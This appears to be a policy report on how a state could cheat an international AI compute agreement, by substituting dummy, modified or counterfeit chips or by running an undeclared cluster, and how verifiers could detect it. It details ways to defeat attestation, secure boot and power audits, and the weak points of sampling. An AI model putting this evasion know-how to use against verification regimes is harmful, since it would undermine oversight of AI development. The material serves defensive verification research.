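# Cheating on AI compute agreements: substituted chips compared with undeclared clusters

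## What an AI compute agreement checks and two ways to cheat

An AI compute agreement is an international agreement that limits artificial intelligence (AI) by limiting the computing power, or compute, used for it. None is in force, but researchers have drafted several. Most drafts would have states report their AI chips (processors built for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100) and let outsiders check the reports. A state that wanted more compute than the rules allow could try to get past these checks by including counterfeit, altered or dummy hardware among the chips it reports, or by running a separate group of chips without reporting them.

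### Why the checks fall on chips

An AI model is the product of data, algorithms and compute. Only compute is a physical asset, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) argues that this makes it easier to control. Electricity is also physical, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that it has so many other uses that accounting for all of it would be far more intrusive than accounting for chips.

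*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sets out the usual case for governing compute, which is that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Training runs need buildings and a lot of power, governments can refuse to export advanced chips, and counting a chip's arithmetic operations gives a rough measure of what it contributed. Ansari also finds that the hardware features a treaty would need most, such as tamper-resistant meters inside the chip, are the least mature.

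Few companies can make these chips, so inspectors know where to start counting. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need. This concentration is one reason why *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips over relying on finding secret data centres. Another is that developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, so a violation need not happen in a single large building.

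### Who checks, and what a state declares

The verifier is the state or body that checks whether the inspected state is keeping an agreement. Baker and colleagues call the inspected state the Prover, a term they take from computer security. The verifier could be an international agency, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or a rival government, as when the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other. In a two-sided agreement, each state would be both verifier and inspected state, and would worry about what the other's inspectors might learn.

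Checking starts with a declaration. In the framework that Baker and colleagues propose, organisations that own or use AI compute on a large scale would confidentially report which clusters (groups of linked chips) they own and how they used compute. A registry of individual chips would help verify ownership but is not strictly necessary. The report on use would cover the models they trained, the data and code they used, intermediate results, and how heavily they used the hardware. Because this information includes a developer's most valuable secrets, the verifier would examine it only through technology that reveals very little, such as a jointly secured computer that returns a verdict of "compliant" or "not compliant".

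Under the framework, the verifier must establish that the declared uses of compute comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. If both are true, all large-scale use complies.

Checking declared uses means confirming that the state ran what it reported and that what it ran was allowed. Ruling out undeclared uses means checking for unreported work on declared clusters and for clusters the state never declared. An undeclared cluster could be at a separate site or in a hidden room in a data centre that inspectors already know about.

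### Substituted chips, undeclared clusters and a third route

Chip substitution means presenting counterfeit, modified or dummy hardware as a genuine declared chip.

A counterfeit chip is made to pass as a declared model but differs from it inside. It might be faster than its stated specification, or it might lack the circuits that are supposed to record its work. Baker and colleagues raise both possibilities for chips from a designer the verifier does not trust.

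A modified chip is a genuine chip that someone has tampered with by altering its circuits or firmware (its built-in low-level software), or by extracting the secret keys it uses to prove its identity. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) warns that Nvidia did not design its current security features to withstand advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip, which an inspected state would have.

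Dummy hardware takes the place of a chip that has been removed. It can be a dead board, a weaker chip or a relabelled one. Tee and Happel describe a remote version, in which the owner moves the real chip elsewhere and leaves a decoy to answer the verifier's location checks.

An undeclared cluster is a group of linked AI chips that the state never reported to the verifier. Its chips may be perfectly genuine.

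The kinds of substitution differ in where the extra computing takes place. Counterfeit and modified chips do it inside a declared data centre, in racks that inspectors visit. Dummy hardware hides the diversion of real chips, meaning their removal from a declared site or a lawful shipment for undeclared use. The diverted chips do the extra computing elsewhere, so a state that uses dummies on a large scale also ends up with an undeclared cluster, and the two routes overlap. Counterfeit and modified chips defeat the framework's check for unreported work on declared clusters, while dummies defeat its check for undeclared clusters.

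A third way to cheat is to run a forbidden job on genuine, declared chips. For example, a state might train a new model on chips that it reports as serving an old one.

Two recent results show how far electrical measurements can expose this. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by a GPU (a graphics processing unit, the most common type of AI chip). Kimpson fitted a statistical model to idle time and inference (running a finished AI model), then tested it on training disguised in five ways. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training. As a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 episodes of training interleaved with declared inference, after a median of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of work that complied with the declaration. That is a good record for one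 chip, but at the same rate 10,000 chips would set off more than a thousand false alarms an hour, so a verifier would need a way to filter them.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, examined how much hidden computation a power record could fail to rule out if the operator was trying to fool the audit. On Nvidia A100 chips, the worst case was 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity, so the power record alone ruled out very little. Even a schedule that matched the energy use of the declared work could hide at least 0.41 of capacity. The figure fell to 0.059 under the tightest restrictions they considered, which gave the verifier powers such as re-running the declared work. The two results are compatible, since recognising training when only idling and inference are allowed is easier than setting an upper bound on the total amount of arithmetic.

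Both verification methods need a sensor on the right chip. If chips have been substituted, the sensor may be on the wrong one, and an undeclared cluster has no sensor.

### Three families of checks

Chip-level assurance is evidence that an individual chip is genuine, unaltered and reporting accurately. Nvidia already sells a version of it. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), each GPU carries a secret fused into the hardware and a certificate that identifies it as an authentic Nvidia device. The GPU derives a signing key from the secret and measurements of its firmware. The person checking validates a chain of five certificates and then a signed report on the GPU's firmware and driver. These checks can expose substituted chips but not a cluster that the state never presents for checking.

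Facility monitoring includes inspectors, cameras and power meters at declared data centres, and satellite images and searches of suspect sites elsewhere. It can catch chips leaving a declared data centre and find an undeclared cluster, but it is poor at detecting counterfeit chips that look genuine and draw the expected amount of power.

Supply-chain monitoring aims to establish a chain of custody, which is a checked record of where each chip has been and who has held it, from the factory until the chip is destroyed. It works mainly against undeclared clusters, by showing that chips are missing, and it may also expose the manufacture of counterfeits. It does little against chips that the owner alters after delivery.

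Whistleblowers, staff interviews and espionage apply to all three families, because every way of cheating needs accomplices. Some researchers would add compliance-locked chips, which would stop or slow down unless someone demonstrated compliance.

### How much computing counts

The basic unit for agreements of this kind is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single step of arithmetic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains a draft treaty, defines the H100-equivalent as the capacity of one Nvidia H100, which is 989 trillion FLOP per second using 16-bit numbers. A chip that is twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents.

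A compute threshold is the amount of computing above which an agreement's rules apply. It can refer to the total operations in a training run or to the speed of a cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten collected the thresholds in four proposals from 2025: the draft by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, and a plan for a global "pause button" by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues. The conversions into H100s below assume 16-bit arithmetic.

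| Proposal | Training run needs a licence or monitoring above | Training run banned above | Cluster needs a licence or monitoring above | Cluster banned above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 H100s | no limit given |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | no limit given | 10²⁵ FLOP | no limit given | no limit given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | about 100 H100s | about 10,000 H100s |
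| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | about 1,000 H100s | about 100,000 H100s |

Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit. Baker and colleagues consider a much larger scale. They aim to verify only the use of thousands of high-end chips, and suggest that a practical limit might be in the hundreds of thousands.

The number of chips a cheater needs varies widely across this range. At full theoretical speed, 100 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about four months, while reaching 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time would take 100,000. Real training runs well below full speed, so a cheater would need more chips or more time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year, which would force a verifier to look for smaller and smaller violations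 unless the agreement also restrained research.

### The choice facing a careful cheater

Suppose a state wants to secretly use extra computing, say 10,000 H100-equivalents for half a year. Would it substitute chips or run an undeclared cluster?

Assuming that a cheater wants to stay undetected excludes some cases, since a state might expel the inspectors and start training in the open. Scher and colleagues treat such overt violations separately because better detection would not prevent them. For these they rely on export controls, sanctions and, if those fail, disruption of the project. A covert cheater must keep its secret for as long as the computing takes, which is usually months for a large training run.

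Baker and colleagues conclude that a cheater who can choose will use the method least likely to be caught, so a verification regime's overall chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of its weakest check. Suppose a verifier would find 90% of undeclared clusters but only 30% of schemes with substituted chips. The cheater would then substitute chips and escape detection 70% of the time, despite the verifier's better search for clusters.

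They add that the safest route may be so expensive that a state accepts more risk on a cheaper one. They also note that a state could mix routes, keeping each violation small enough to pass its check even though the total is large. To counter this, they suggest a buffer, such as setting the threshold for each check at half the level that the agreement as a whole is meant to enforce.

Searches of research papers posted since June 2025 found no direct comparison of substituted chips with undeclared clusters. In the closest work, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) compare different kinds of undeclared clusters and judge underwater sites a much harder way to cheat than underground or disguised ones.

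Koopmanschap and Barten separate the control of monitored chips from the tracking of new chips and the search for hidden capacity, and conclude that the search fails first as the threshold falls. On its own, that would suggest that a cheater should use an undeclared cluster. But their confidence about monitored chips rests on the authorities' ability to cut the power to a declared facility as a last resort. Doing so would stop every chip in the facility, including counterfeits, but not a genuine chip that had already been removed and replaced with a dummy.

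## What substituting chips would take and how much computing it would gain

A state that passes off the wrong hardware as a declared chip has to satisfy whatever check the verifier makes. If inspectors only count the boards in a rack, a board that doesn't work is enough. If every chip must answer a cryptographic challenge, the state has to break into genuine chips or manufacture new ones with keys that the verifier accepts. Stricter checks make substitution much more expensive and require many more accomplices, but the state gains no more computing per device.

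People must also write and run the software for the forbidden computing, whatever hardware it uses. For a rough guide to the number needed, Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers on three large models: 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. They add that automation could shrink such teams. The accomplices described below would be needed in addition to these people.

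### Dummy hardware

To replace a declared chip with a dummy, a state needs only a stand-in, such as a dead board or a weaker chip. It doesn't need a chip design, a factory or a security flaw. The stand-in costs little compared with an H100, for which Baker and colleagues use a price of $30,000. Smugglers, who have far fewer resources than a state, have already used stand-ins to hide missing chips.

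Substituting chips would require technicians to swap the boards, managers to sign the inventory, and people to move the real chips and run them elsewhere. Chip designers and factory staff would not need to know about it. A few people could swap a few dozen chips, but 10,000 H100s fill 1,250 eight-chip servers, and emptying those servers without the rest of the staff noticing would be much harder.

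Better checks make dummies harder to pass off as working chips. A power meter would expose a dead board, so the stand-in would have to draw about as much current as a working chip. If the verifier asks for the results of declared work, the state has to produce them on other hardware. A signed identity report is even harder to supply, because the secret key is inside the chip that was removed. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting this key the main security problem for remote location checks, since anyone who extracts it can make the chip appear to be somewhere else. A state that can extract the key has the skills to modify chips, so it no longer depends on cheap stand-ins.

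### Modified chips

A modified chip already has the right label and a certified identity, so the state only has to bypass the features meant to keep the chip's reports accurate.

The most important of these features are secure boot and confidential computing. Secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved system software. Baker and colleagues would use it to ensure that every chip keeps a signed record of its work. Confidential computing encrypts data while the chip is working on it and lets an outsider check what software is running. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch, producing a report called an attestation. The signature traces back to the manufacturer's root of trust, the master key on which all the others depend. A state that defeated secure boot could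 run software that leaves jobs out of the record. If it extracted the signing key, it could sign a false record.

The work would require a small team of security specialists to find a weakness, technicians to exploit it, and operators to schedule the hidden jobs. Nobody at the chip's designer or factory would have to take part.

Operators would need to find the weakness only once, but the effort of exploiting it across a fleet depends on the kind of weakness. They could load altered firmware onto a whole fleet the way they install ordinary updates. Physical work on each board would be slower. If a technician could alter ten chips a day, a fleet of 50,000 would take 5,000 working days, or about a year for 20 technicians, any of whom could reveal the cheating.

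A state might not need to exploit a security weakness to run dishonest firmware. In typical versions of secure boot, the vendor decides which software is approved, so a vendor that answers to the inspected state can sign the dishonest firmware. Baker and colleagues suggest revoking the designer's signing keys and letting the verifier approve software instead.

### How well security features have held up

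Baker and colleagues call the track record of hardware security features "mixed at best". In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related technologies. One expert told Baker and colleagues that security researchers had broken every hardware security module (a component built only to guard secrets) they had got hold of.

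Some of the causes lie in how companies design chips. Making a chip more secure can slow it down and delay its release. Academics whom Baker and colleagues interviewed said that hardware companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Nvidia had no programme that paid outsiders for finding flaws. Its GPUs also lacked the reserved region for security functions that many of the interviewed experts recommended.

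Other difficulties would remain even if companies took more care. The verifier may trust neither the designer nor the manufacturer, and the chips sit in buildings that the inspected state controls. After production, manufacturers usually cannot repair flaws in the hardware or in firmware permanently burned into the chip. Replacing 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre GPUs Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

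Most findings since then have been discouraging. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for under $1,000 that observes the traffic between a server's main processor and its memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. They used the device to extract the key that an Intel processor uses to attest that it is genuine, from a machine with a fully trusted, up-to-date status. They then passed Nvidia's confidential computing check while running GPU workloads without any protection, by presenting an attestation from an Nvidia chip in a different computer.

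The attack went through the main processor and did not take the secret out of the GPU, but it still matters for an agreement because a valid report no longer shows that it came from the machine that was supposed to have produced it. Intel has indicated that no update can fix the memory encryption in its current processors. Intel's own notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeats that the company does not promise protection against physical attacks of this type. That may be acceptable to a cloud customer who trusts the data centre's owner, but under an AI agreement the owner is the party under suspicion.

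One stolen key would not be enough for a whole fleet if the verifier kept a list of chips. Chuang and colleagues could use a leaked key to sign forged reports on any processor, but a verifier expecting 50,000 different identities would notice the same one appearing repeatedly. They describe a similar defence, in which users accept only specific processors known to be in physically secure places. A state would then have to extract a key from every chip or find a flaw it could exploit without keys.

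Secure boot has also failed on other devices. According to Red Hot Cyber's *NVIDIA Tegra X2 Vulnerability* (2026), the researcher Amber Katze cracked it on the Tegra X2, an embedded Nvidia chip, with an attack that requires access to the device's USB port. ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* (2026) describes 11 small start-up programs, signed by Microsoft, whose decade-old flaws let attackers bypass secure boot.

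Baker and colleagues had cited iPhones as an example of improved security because publicly known ways around secure boot worked only on phones with software several years out of date. *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a new flaw in the permanent start-up code of two older generations of Apple chips. Exploiting it requires physical access, but the flaw cannot be fixed on the affected chips. The same method does not appear to work on the A14 and later chips, and it does not directly compromise the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor. Newer designs can be more secure, but a verifier has to deal with the chips already installed.

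None of these attacks was shown to control an H100's own start-up process. Some recent GPU flaws are also little use to a cheating owner. University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* describes GPUBreach, a memory attack that can give an intruder complete control of a computer, which the owner already has. A related attack, GPUThor, matters most where several users share a GPU. TNW's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the four cards confirmed to be vulnerable are workstation models, and that the researchers found no corrupted bits on high-bandwidth memory, the kind used in leading AI chips.

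AI is making security flaws easier to find. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that models at the two companies independently found the same flaw in EDK II, open-source code that most hardware makers use for the first software a computer runs. In a laboratory test, Google's researchers used the flaw to start an unsigned operating system with Secure Boot still on. Google found the flaw in May, Anthropic's model found it in early September, and the EDK II project published its advisory on October 22. The fix could take months to reach deployed machines, according to Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026).

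Repairs are lagging behind discoveries in other software too. Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in open-source projects by November 2 and knew of patches for 629. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) surveys how designers can use the same kind of model to check a chip before manufacture. For hardware already in service, the attacker is more likely to have the advantage, because they need only one flaw that nobody can patch and have no reason to report it.

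One proposed remedy is to move the security functions into a separate device. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure around the AI chip, with a second processor inside that checks how the chip is used. All sides could inspect the design, and it would have to withstand tampering by states, although early versions might need to compromise on security. Until such a device exists, a verifier should assume that a capable state can modify at least some of its declared chips.

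### Counterfeit chips

A counterfeit requires a working chip design, an advanced factory and identity keys that the verifier accepts.

The chip design may be the easiest thing for the state to get. Baker and colleagues cite reports that thieves have already taken much of the design of leading AI chips. Turning stolen files into a different chip that passes for the original would take more work. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, with details measured in nanometres, and the software used to design a single chip can run on 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores at once. The state would also need scarce high-bandwidth memory and one of the few factories that can make such chips.

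Manufacturing also involves many people who could notice a change to the chip. A factory prints each layer of a chip through a mask, a kind of stencil, so altering the circuits means altering masks. An interviewee with experience of hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people in the company would normally know about such a change. The interviewee said that software enforces approval requirements, several layers of staff sign off, the process leaves a paper trail, and engineers test the chips for anomalies. This is one person's account of an ordinary company. A state could set up a smaller and more secretive process, but it could not easily do without the people who prepare the masks, run the machines and test the output.

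Identity keys are a separate obstacle. A perfect copy of an H100 would still fail an attestation check, because its key would not trace back to Nvidia's root of trust. The counterfeiter would need either the manufacturer's cooperation or, for each counterfeit, a key extracted from a different genuine chip. A state that owned that many real chips and could break into them could instead use cheap dummies or modify the real chips in place.

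The cost would include design, masks, factory time, memory and testing, all paid for before the first chip did any hidden work. A state would have to spread that cost over tens of thousands of chips to make the substitution worthwhile.

### The computing gained per chip

Suppose the state wants to secretly use 10,000 H100-equivalents for half a year, as in the earlier example. At full theoretical speed, they would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

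A dummy chip computes little or nothing, so replacing 10,000 H100s with dummies only frees those H100s for use elsewhere. The state gains no computing overall, and it still has to find a building, power and staff for the chips it removed.

A modified chip stays in its rack and has declared work to do. It can contribute only the share of its time that the state can hide. If that share is *h*, then *N* chips yield *N* × *h* H100-equivalents. With *h* at 20%, the state must alter 50,000 H100s to gain 10,000:

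50,000 × 0.20 = 10,000

An undeclared cluster would need only 10,000 genuine H100s, because every chip could be used full-time for forbidden work. A state with 30,000 declared H100s could not reach the target by modifying chips, since a fifth of its fleet is only 6,000.

Hiding more than 20% of capacity could expose the modification, which controls what the chip reports but not what instruments outside the chip may measure. Baker and colleagues propose power meters and devices that sample the data passing between chips, which a verifier could use to notice that declared jobs were running too slowly or using too much electricity. Kimpson, Baker and Graham's findings give an idea of the range, with 41% of capacity able to stay hidden under looser audits and 5.9% under tighter ones. To gain 10,000 H100-equivalents, a state would have to alter about 24,400 chips at 41% and about 169,500 at 5.9%.

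Hidden jobs also take time away from declared ones. If the 50,000 chips would otherwise have been busy, they can do only as much declared work as 40,000 chips could, and the state must either invent the missing results or explain why the work took so long. It is easier to hide jobs in time the chips would have spent idle, provided the verifier believes they were idle.

The state would need to modify five chips to gain as much computing as one undeclared chip provides, but it already owns its declared fleet and would pay only for the modification. Buying 10,000 extra H100s for an undeclared cluster would cost about $300 million at $30,000 each, which equals $6,000 for each of 50,000 modified chips. Modification is therefore cheaper than buying chips for a separate cluster if it costs less than $6,000 per chip, including research. A firmware change might cost far less. The size of the declared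 fleet and the share of time that the state can hide therefore limit it more than money does.

A counterfeit can add computing that the verifier does not know exists. Suppose each chip is declared as an H100 but runs 20% faster. It finishes an H100's declared work in about 83% of the time, and at its true speed the remaining time is worth 0.2 H100-equivalents. The state again needs 50,000 chips to gain 10,000 H100-equivalents. If each counterfeit were twice as fast as declared, the state would need 10,000 chips. In general, a chip declared as an H100 that runs at *s* times that speed yields *s* − 1 extra H100-equivalents while keeping up with its declared work.

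| Method | Assumption | H100-equivalents gained per device | Devices needed for 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy | frees one H100 for full-time use elsewhere | 1 | 10,000 |
| Modified H100 | hides 5.9% of its time | 0.059 | about 169,500 |
| Modified H100 | hides 20% of its time | 0.2 | 50,000 |
| Modified H100 | hides 41% of its time | 0.41 | about 24,400 |
| Counterfeit H100 | 20% faster than declared | 0.2 | 50,000 |
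| Counterfeit H100 | twice as fast as declared | 1 | 10,000 |
| Undeclared cluster | genuine H100s in full-time use | 1 | 10,000 |

Understating a chip's speed would hide undeclared work from compute accounting, in which a verifier checks that the declared work explains everything the chips could have done. In one version that Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier calculates the chip time the declared work needed by dividing its number of operations by the chip's theoretical speed and by the fraction of that speed that software can achieve in practice. If the stated speed is too low, the result is too high, so the declared work seems to fill hours that the chips could have spent on other work.

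The extra speed is hard to conceal if power use is metered, because raising a chip's clock rate increases its power use by a larger percentage than its speed. To run 20% faster than an H100 on the same power, a counterfeit would need a more efficient design or a better manufacturing process.

Better software could produce the same error without any counterfeits. Baker and colleagues say training runs commonly achieve around 50% of a chip's theoretical speed. If the verifier took that as the maximum and the state's engineers reached 60%, genuine H100s would have the same spare capacity as counterfeits that were 20% faster. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend that verifiers assume a high fraction, although an honest state with less skilled engineers might then be unable to account for all its computing.

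### When the state controls a chip factory

A state with its own advanced factory already has the most expensive part of what it needs to counterfeit chips. It can order a change of masks and choose who handles it, although the people who approve, print and test the chips will still know. If the state also controls the designer of the declared chip model, the manufacturer can put valid, certified identity keys into altered chips, so the keys are no longer an obstacle. The remaining cost is roughly that of developing a second version of an existing product.

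Such a state could also plant a weakness in every chip at the design stage and use it later, wherever it wanted. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* notes that vulnerabilities introduced before fabrication can go undetected until after chips are deployed. The factory would print the approved masks as usual, so only the designers who planted the flaw and the operators who used it would have to know. This would save the cost of looking for a weakness and make modification much cheaper. Taking apart a random sample of finished chips to check that they match the disclosed design would not be enough, since the verifier would also have to establish that the design itself contained no backdoor.

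Yet a state with a chip factory has less reason to counterfeit. Instead of making 50,000 chips that are each 20% faster than declared, it could gain the same computing power by making 10,000 ordinary chips and not declaring them. Secretly faster chips make sense mainly where the verifier counts every chip that leaves the factory.

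## How inspectors could catch substituted chips

Substituted chips sit in declared racks, where inspectors can examine them. The verifier has a list of every declared chip and can choose at random which ones to test. Testing a few hundred can be enough to expose a scheme involving tens of thousands of chips.

### Random samples

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) adapts the methods of nuclear inspectors to AI chips. Inspectors would arrive at short notice and pick identifiers at random from the list of chips reported at the site. The operator would give them access to those chips, and they would check that each one was present and that nobody had tampered with it.

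The chance of catching at least one substituted chip is

1 − (1 − *fs*)ⁿ

where *f* is the share of declared chips that the state has substituted, *s* is the chance that the test exposes a substituted chip, and *n* is the number of chips drawn. A single draw exposes the scheme with probability *fs*, because inspectors have to pick a bad chip and the test has to work on it. The state escapes only if all *n* draws fail. Baker gives a version of the formula for a perfect test, in which *s* is 1.

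Suppose a state has declared 500,000 chips and wants to gain 10,000 H100-equivalents. It could alter 50,000 chips and use a fifth of their time for hidden work, or replace 10,000 chips with dummies and run the real ones elsewhere.

| Substituted chips | Share of fleet (*f*) | Chance that the test works (*s*) | Draws for a 99% chance of a catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 altered | 10% | 100% | 44 |
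| 50,000 altered | 10% | 10% | 459 |
| 10,000 dummies | 2% | 100% | 228 |

In the first case, inspectors need to test fewer than one chip in 10,000. If tests exposed altered chips as reliably as dummies, inspectors would find altered chips more easily because there are five times as many of them. Altering chips is safer for the state than using dummies only if the test exposes fewer than one in five of the altered chips that inspectors test.

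The number of draws needed depends on the share of chips substituted, not on the size of the fleet. But if the amount that matters stays at 10,000 H100-equivalents as the fleet grows, that share shrinks and inspectors need more draws. Finding at least one of 10,000 dummies among 5 million chips would take about 2,300 draws. In an extreme case, Baker calculated that a 90% chance of finding at least one of 10,000 chips among 2.5 billion would require about 580,000 examinations a year.

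A clean result applies only to the time of the inspection, so inspectors would have to return at unpredictable intervals. Sampling 228 chips every month would require 2,736 tests a year, or about 0.5% of the 500,000 chips.

### Where the formula can mislead

The formula treats the draws as independent, as if inspectors could pick the same chip twice. In practice they would not, so their chance of catching a substituted chip is slightly better than the formula gives. The formula's other assumptions can fail in ways that help the state.

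Inspectors have to sample chips from the whole fleet. Suppose the 500,000 chips are spread evenly over ten data centres and all the dummies are in one of them. Inspectors who visit only two sites, picked at random, have at most a 20% chance of finding a dummy, however many chips they test there.

The operator must also have no chance to prepare the chips once it knows which ones inspectors have picked. With a few hours' warning, technicians could put genuine chips in the chosen slots. Baker suggests watching room exits during inspections. Sites would also have to keep chips for a minimum period, so that an operator could not always claim that the chosen ones had just left the site.

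The second row of the table takes *s* to mean that the test works on one altered chip in ten, so inspectors get another chance with each chip they test. But the 10% might be the chance that the test works at all against the state's method of alteration. If so, a test that fails on one altered chip fails on all of them, and the chance of a catch never rises above 10%, whether inspectors test 44 chips or 44,000.

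The formula also leaves out false alarms. A test that wrongly flags 1% of genuine chips would flag four or five in a sample of 459, so the verifier would need a second, more reliable test before accusing anyone.

### When every chip has the same alteration

A larger sample does not help if the state has altered the chip design so that every chip leaves the factory with the same hidden feature. In that case *f* is 1, and every chip inspectors draw is altered. But comparing declared chips with one another shows no difference, and the verifier may have no clean chip to use as a reference. Detection then depends entirely on *s*, and if the test cannot detect the alteration, inspectors will miss it even if they test all 500,000 chips.

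Because every chip in this case contains the evidence, inspectors can concentrate on a few and use tests that would be too slow or expensive for a sample of hundreds.

### Chip tests, from cheap to costly

The cheapest test is to read each chip's serial number, but Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers are unreliable against deliberate cheating. If technicians can change the numbers, a state could keep a few hundred genuine chips ready and relabel them to match whichever chips inspectors pick, which would defeat random sampling.

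A secret key inside the chip is harder to move. A physical unclonable function could also identify the chip, using tiny random manufacturing differences as a fingerprint. Scher and Thiergart rate secure chip identification as highly feasible within one to three years, although Ansari cites a warning that unclonable functions need more research. An identity check exposes dead boards and counterfeits that lack a valid key, but not modified chips. The TEE.fail attack showed that a valid identity report can come from a machine other than the one being inspected, so inspectors would need to isolate the chip before testing it.

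With little extra effort, inspectors can also run a timed benchmark, in which they give the chip a calculation with freshly chosen numbers, check the answer and measure how long it took. A dead board produces no answer, and a weaker chip takes too long unless it can pass the job to a faster one. Baker and colleagues suggest a related check on a cluster's memory, in which the verifier fills most of the memory with data and then reads the data back.

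Benchmarks are much less useful against counterfeit and modified chips. A good result shows that a chip is at least as fast as declared, but a counterfeit with twice the declared speed could run at half speed during the test. A modified chip may calculate exactly as a genuine one does and differ only in what it records.

Power and temperature readings taken during the benchmark add some protection. A dummy that relays the job to another chip would probably draw too little power and stay too cool. A counterfeit with a more efficient design might also draw less power than a real H100. Electrical fingerprinting compares a chip's emitted signals with those of a known clean chip. It typically misses changes smaller than a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the design, according to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015).

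An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so a ten-thousandth of them is still 8 million. The circuits that matter can be much smaller. Ansari describes a proposed block that checks a chip's licence to operate and needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Inspectors would have to look inside the chip to find a change of that size.

X-ray and infrared scanning could in theory detect substituted chips without damaging them. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that these methods have so far either needed a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, or lacked resolution. A coarser scan might still reveal a missing or extra piece of silicon inside the chip's package.

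The most detailed test destroys the chip. Technicians strip away its layers and photograph them with an electron microscope, and software compares the images with the design files. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* describes a 2023 trial on four chips. The researchers could not alter the finished chips, so one of them changed the design files to create 40 mismatches. The others then searched for them without knowing where they were.

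In a test on four chips, researchers used software to analyse images of the circuitry and found 37 of 40 changes. All three misses were on the chip with the smallest features, at 28 nanometres. The software also wrongly flagged 500 unaltered cells (small blocks of circuitry that carry out logical operations) out of more than 1.5 million. When Dorschel and colleagues analysed the same images with a better method, they found every change and had fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. They also found that some functional changes don't show up in such images, although designers could prevent this by planning for inspection.

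Leading AI chips are larger and have finer details than the chips in the trial. At the trial's original false-alarm rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce roughly 300,000 false alarms, and each would need to be checked again. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning only the parts that matter most, such as a security module.

Inspectors could save time by taking apart many copies of a chip at once, each down to a different layer. If the alteration is in the shared design, 100 chips would be enough to check every layer of a 100-layer chip. But if the state has altered a single layer in only a tenth of the fleet, inspectors would need 44 chips for each layer to have a 99% chance of seeing the change. That comes to 4,400 chips, which would cost $132 million at $30,000 each.

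Even perfect images would not show altered firmware that the state loaded after manufacture. Baker and colleagues propose checking the design itself for backdoors by proving mathematically how small, simple parts behave and by having outside experts attack it. Such proofs take a lot of labour and are hard to apply to complex hardware. Ilhan and colleagues surveyed ways to verify a chip's design and manufacture, and concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary (cited in Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*).

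### Compute accounting and power metering

A verifier that cannot determine what is inside a chip can still use compute accounting without relying on the chip's own records. Electricity meters show how many hours the chips were active, and the verifier checks the declared work by re-running random parts of it on computers it trusts.

Baker and colleagues describe three versions. The first converts the declared operations into hours of chip time, and its main source of error is utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that the software achieves. Utilisation can be anywhere from under 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. Suppose 10,000 H100s run for 1,000 hours, or 10 million chip-hours, and the verifier assumes 50% utilisation. If an honest state's software reaches only 40%, its declared operations would account for only 8 million chip-hours. The other 2 million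 would look the same as a fifth of the cluster doing hidden work. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help such a state make its software more efficient.

The calculation also needs the chip's true peak speed. The verifier could determine this without a benchmark, using images of the circuits to work out how many operations the chip can perform per clock cycle and electromagnetic measurements to find the clock speed.

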